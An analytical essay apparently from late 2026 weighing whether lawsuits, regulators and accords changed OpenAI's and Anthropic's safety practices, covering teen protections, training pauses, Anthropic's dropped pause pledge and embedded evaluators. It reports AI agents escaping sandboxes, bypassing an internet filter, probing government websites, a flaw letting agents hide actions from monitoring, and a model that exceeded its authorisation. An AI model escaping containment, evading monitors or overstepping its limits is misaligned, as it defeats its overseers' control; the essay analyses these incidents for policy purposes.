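OpenAI chose to estimate users' ages rather than verify them. *Building towards age prediction* (OpenAI, 2025) announced the plan on 16 September, after two weeks of talks with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers. Adam Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee the same day. Altman (2025) acknowledged that day in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that protecting teenagers conflicted with users' privacy and freedom, and OpenAI said it would put teenagers' safety first.

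OpenAI's age prediction system arrived in January 2026. It estimates a user's age from how old the account is, when the user is active and how they use ChatGPT, and applies the teenage settings when the user's age is uncertain, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety* (2026). By then OpenAI faced more lawsuits, but it had announced the plan before most of them were filed.

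The lawsuits may not have caused GPT-4o's retirement. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT two weeks later. It gave as its reason that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and didn't mention the lawsuits. But OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much, leaves behind lawsuits*.

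OpenAI had first tried to retire GPT-4o in early August 2025, before the Raines sued, so the suits can't explain why it first wanted to drop the model. It restored GPT-4o for paying customers after they protested, and in October Altman promised to keep it available to paying adults. The suits may explain why OpenAI was more willing to upset those customers the second time. Even then, it left GPT-4o available to other companies' software.

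The latest change, ChatGPT for Teens, followed lawsuits against OpenAI, but the evidence doesn't show that they caused it. OpenAI launched it on 18 August 2026 while facing a string of lawsuits, according to ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). Florida had sued in June. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes it as building on the earlier controls and age prediction. The company said no specific problem involving children had prompted it, according to Origo's *Szigorít az OpenAI* (2026), which cites the BBC.

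ChatGPT now reminds teenagers that it is an AI and that they should take breaks. A simpler explanation for these features is a California law, in force since January, that requires companion chatbots to give minors both reminders. The law may well cover ChatGPT.

### After the agent incidents

The developers' responses to the agent breaches of 2026 are much more relevant to catastrophic risk. Most of the legal action came after them:

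| Date in 2026 | What developers did | What outsiders did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role in the Hugging Face breach | |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks | |
| 24 August | | Alabama issues a subpoena, and the EU sends its first questions |
| 28 August | OpenAI ends the hold on its largest planned training run | |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has halted some evaluations and training | |
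| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 29 September | | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | |
| 14 October | | Eight states sue OpenAI |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four outside evaluators | California sues OpenAI |

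The August pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models that OpenAI was preparing to release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The pause came before the subpoena and the EU's questions, so neither can have caused it. OpenAI let its largest run go ahead four days after both, so they don't seem to have prolonged the pause much.

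Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) attributed the September pause to a new escape on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to block its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most 11 days.

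OpenAI made a substantial change in that time. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes training and testing models in an offline environment with several layers of isolation. OpenAI then had its strongest models try to break out. They found ways to escape from virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before restarting training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026).

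Outsiders have checked only part of this. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

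The breaches best explain the new containment. OpenAI could see how its agents had got out and needed to stop them before it could safely continue training. Legal risk may have contributed, because a multistate subpoena and an FTC investigation predated the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa's attorney general and 14 colleagues wrote to Altman in August. But no public evidence shows that OpenAI would have done less without this legal pressure.

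Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Misconfigured evaluations had led to its intrusions, so stopping them was the obvious response. The stop also meant that Anthropic learned less in those weeks about how well its models could hack.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of a developer holding back a model. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI therefore dropped the planned October release.

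Several pressures could have contributed to the decision. OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for companies to withhold a model whose risk is unacceptable, and another break-in would have given plaintiffs a stronger case. Businesses also don't want to buy an agent that ignores its instructions. The decision came after the test results, and nobody outside the company is known to have demanded it.

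### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles increasingly dangerous models. Under the new version, effective from 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (both February 2026). The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

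The timing of the change is some evidence against the idea that outside pressure holds developers to their promises. When Anthropic made the change, the EU's duties had applied to it for more than six months, California's SB 53 was in force, and the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors was awaiting final approval. Anthropic submitted a draft S-1 within about three months of the change.

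None of these pressures imposed a heavy penalty for dropping the pledge. The European Commission couldn't impose fines until August, and the Code lets a company decide how much risk it will accept. SB 53 requires a developer that changes its safety framework to publish the new version and justify the change, but not to keep the old one. The change caused no injury that anyone could have sued over. A pause would have lost Anthropic customers and hurt its investors.

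Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of protection by the time it had a model that needed the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protection in May 2025, the policy had general capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning signs Anthropic had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that it had published its revisions.

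Anthropic stopped some of its work in August, which shows that a company can pause without a pledge. But that pause lasted weeks and followed actual intrusions. The old pledge would have mattered most if a model looked dangerous before anything had gone wrong, competitors were close behind, and adequate safeguards were months away.

### Safety frameworks and outside evaluators

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks before the laws that now require them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and other leading developers followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would each publish one. The EU finished its Code of Practice in July 2025, and California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

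European and state law therefore can't explain why the first frameworks exist, though they help explain why developers keep publishing them. Governments at Seoul may deserve some credit for the frameworks that companies published later. European and state law also can't explain some of the safeguards. More than two months before the EU's duties began, Anthropic applied its third-level protections to Claude Opus 4 because its tests couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons.

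Outside evaluation also began voluntarily. In November 2024 the American and British safety institutes published the results of a joint test they ran on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The model completed 90% of the cyber tasks for non-experts but 36% of those at apprentice level, and the testers got it to give answers it should have refused, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. In 2025 METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports using unpublished documents and interviews with staff.

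In autumn 2026, Anthropic began letting outsiders see more of its work. Amodei committed the company on 12 September to "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said a METR team had begun work with access similar to an employee's. It said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but couldn't publish everything relevant to them.

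The six METR staff have Anthropic computers and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, the models' architecture or legally privileged documents. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's latest risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

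Because of the exception for privileged documents, lawsuits can hinder outside evaluation. If a company has its lawyers investigate a breach because it expects to be sued, the evaluators may never see some of the most useful findings.

Financial ties are another weakness. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

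OpenAI's agreements are narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the ones it signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

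Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and doesn't mention Altman's pledge. This makes the accord a plausible cause of OpenAI's agreements, especially as the companies later agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. The accord can't have caused Anthropic's commitment, which came 17 days before the accord. California's lawsuit and OpenAI's agreements both became public on 16 November, but the lawsuit can't have caused the agreements because the company must have negotiated the terms beforehand.

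The summer's breaches, and the companies' wish to show that they could manage them without slowing down for long, fit the dates of both companies' programmes better than the EU's Code does. Both had signed the Code in 2025, and it requires outside testing before a model goes on the market. But it explains the programmes poorly, because OpenAI's first assessments concern models in training and internal use, where lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies at all.

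### Where outside pressure made a difference

The evidence that outside pressure changed a developer's conduct is strongest in copyright, where a settlement requires Anthropic to destroy its pirated books. Among safety practices, the evidence is strongest for Character.AI's limits on minors, followed by the timing of OpenAI's parental controls.

The evidence that outside pressure changed practices bearing on catastrophic risk is strongest for foreign governments. OpenAI and Anthropic both credit Britain's AI Security Institute with finding specific weaknesses that they then fixed. The evidence for Canada's influence is also fairly strong. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it might refer users to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It promised better detection and direct contact with the police only after ministers summoned it over the Tumbler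 Ridge killings. Neither government relied on a law that could have compelled the companies to act.

Outside pressure does not appear to have changed how well developers protect their model weights from hostile states. The EU's Code sets a security standard for less capable attackers, and the Commission asked about security in August, but no developer has publicly attributed an improvement to either. Plaintiffs have no grounds to sue until a thief uses a stolen model to harm someone.

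There is also no sign that a lawsuit, insurer or shareholder has made a developer expand its tests for biological weapons risks, or slow the use of AI to build more capable AI.
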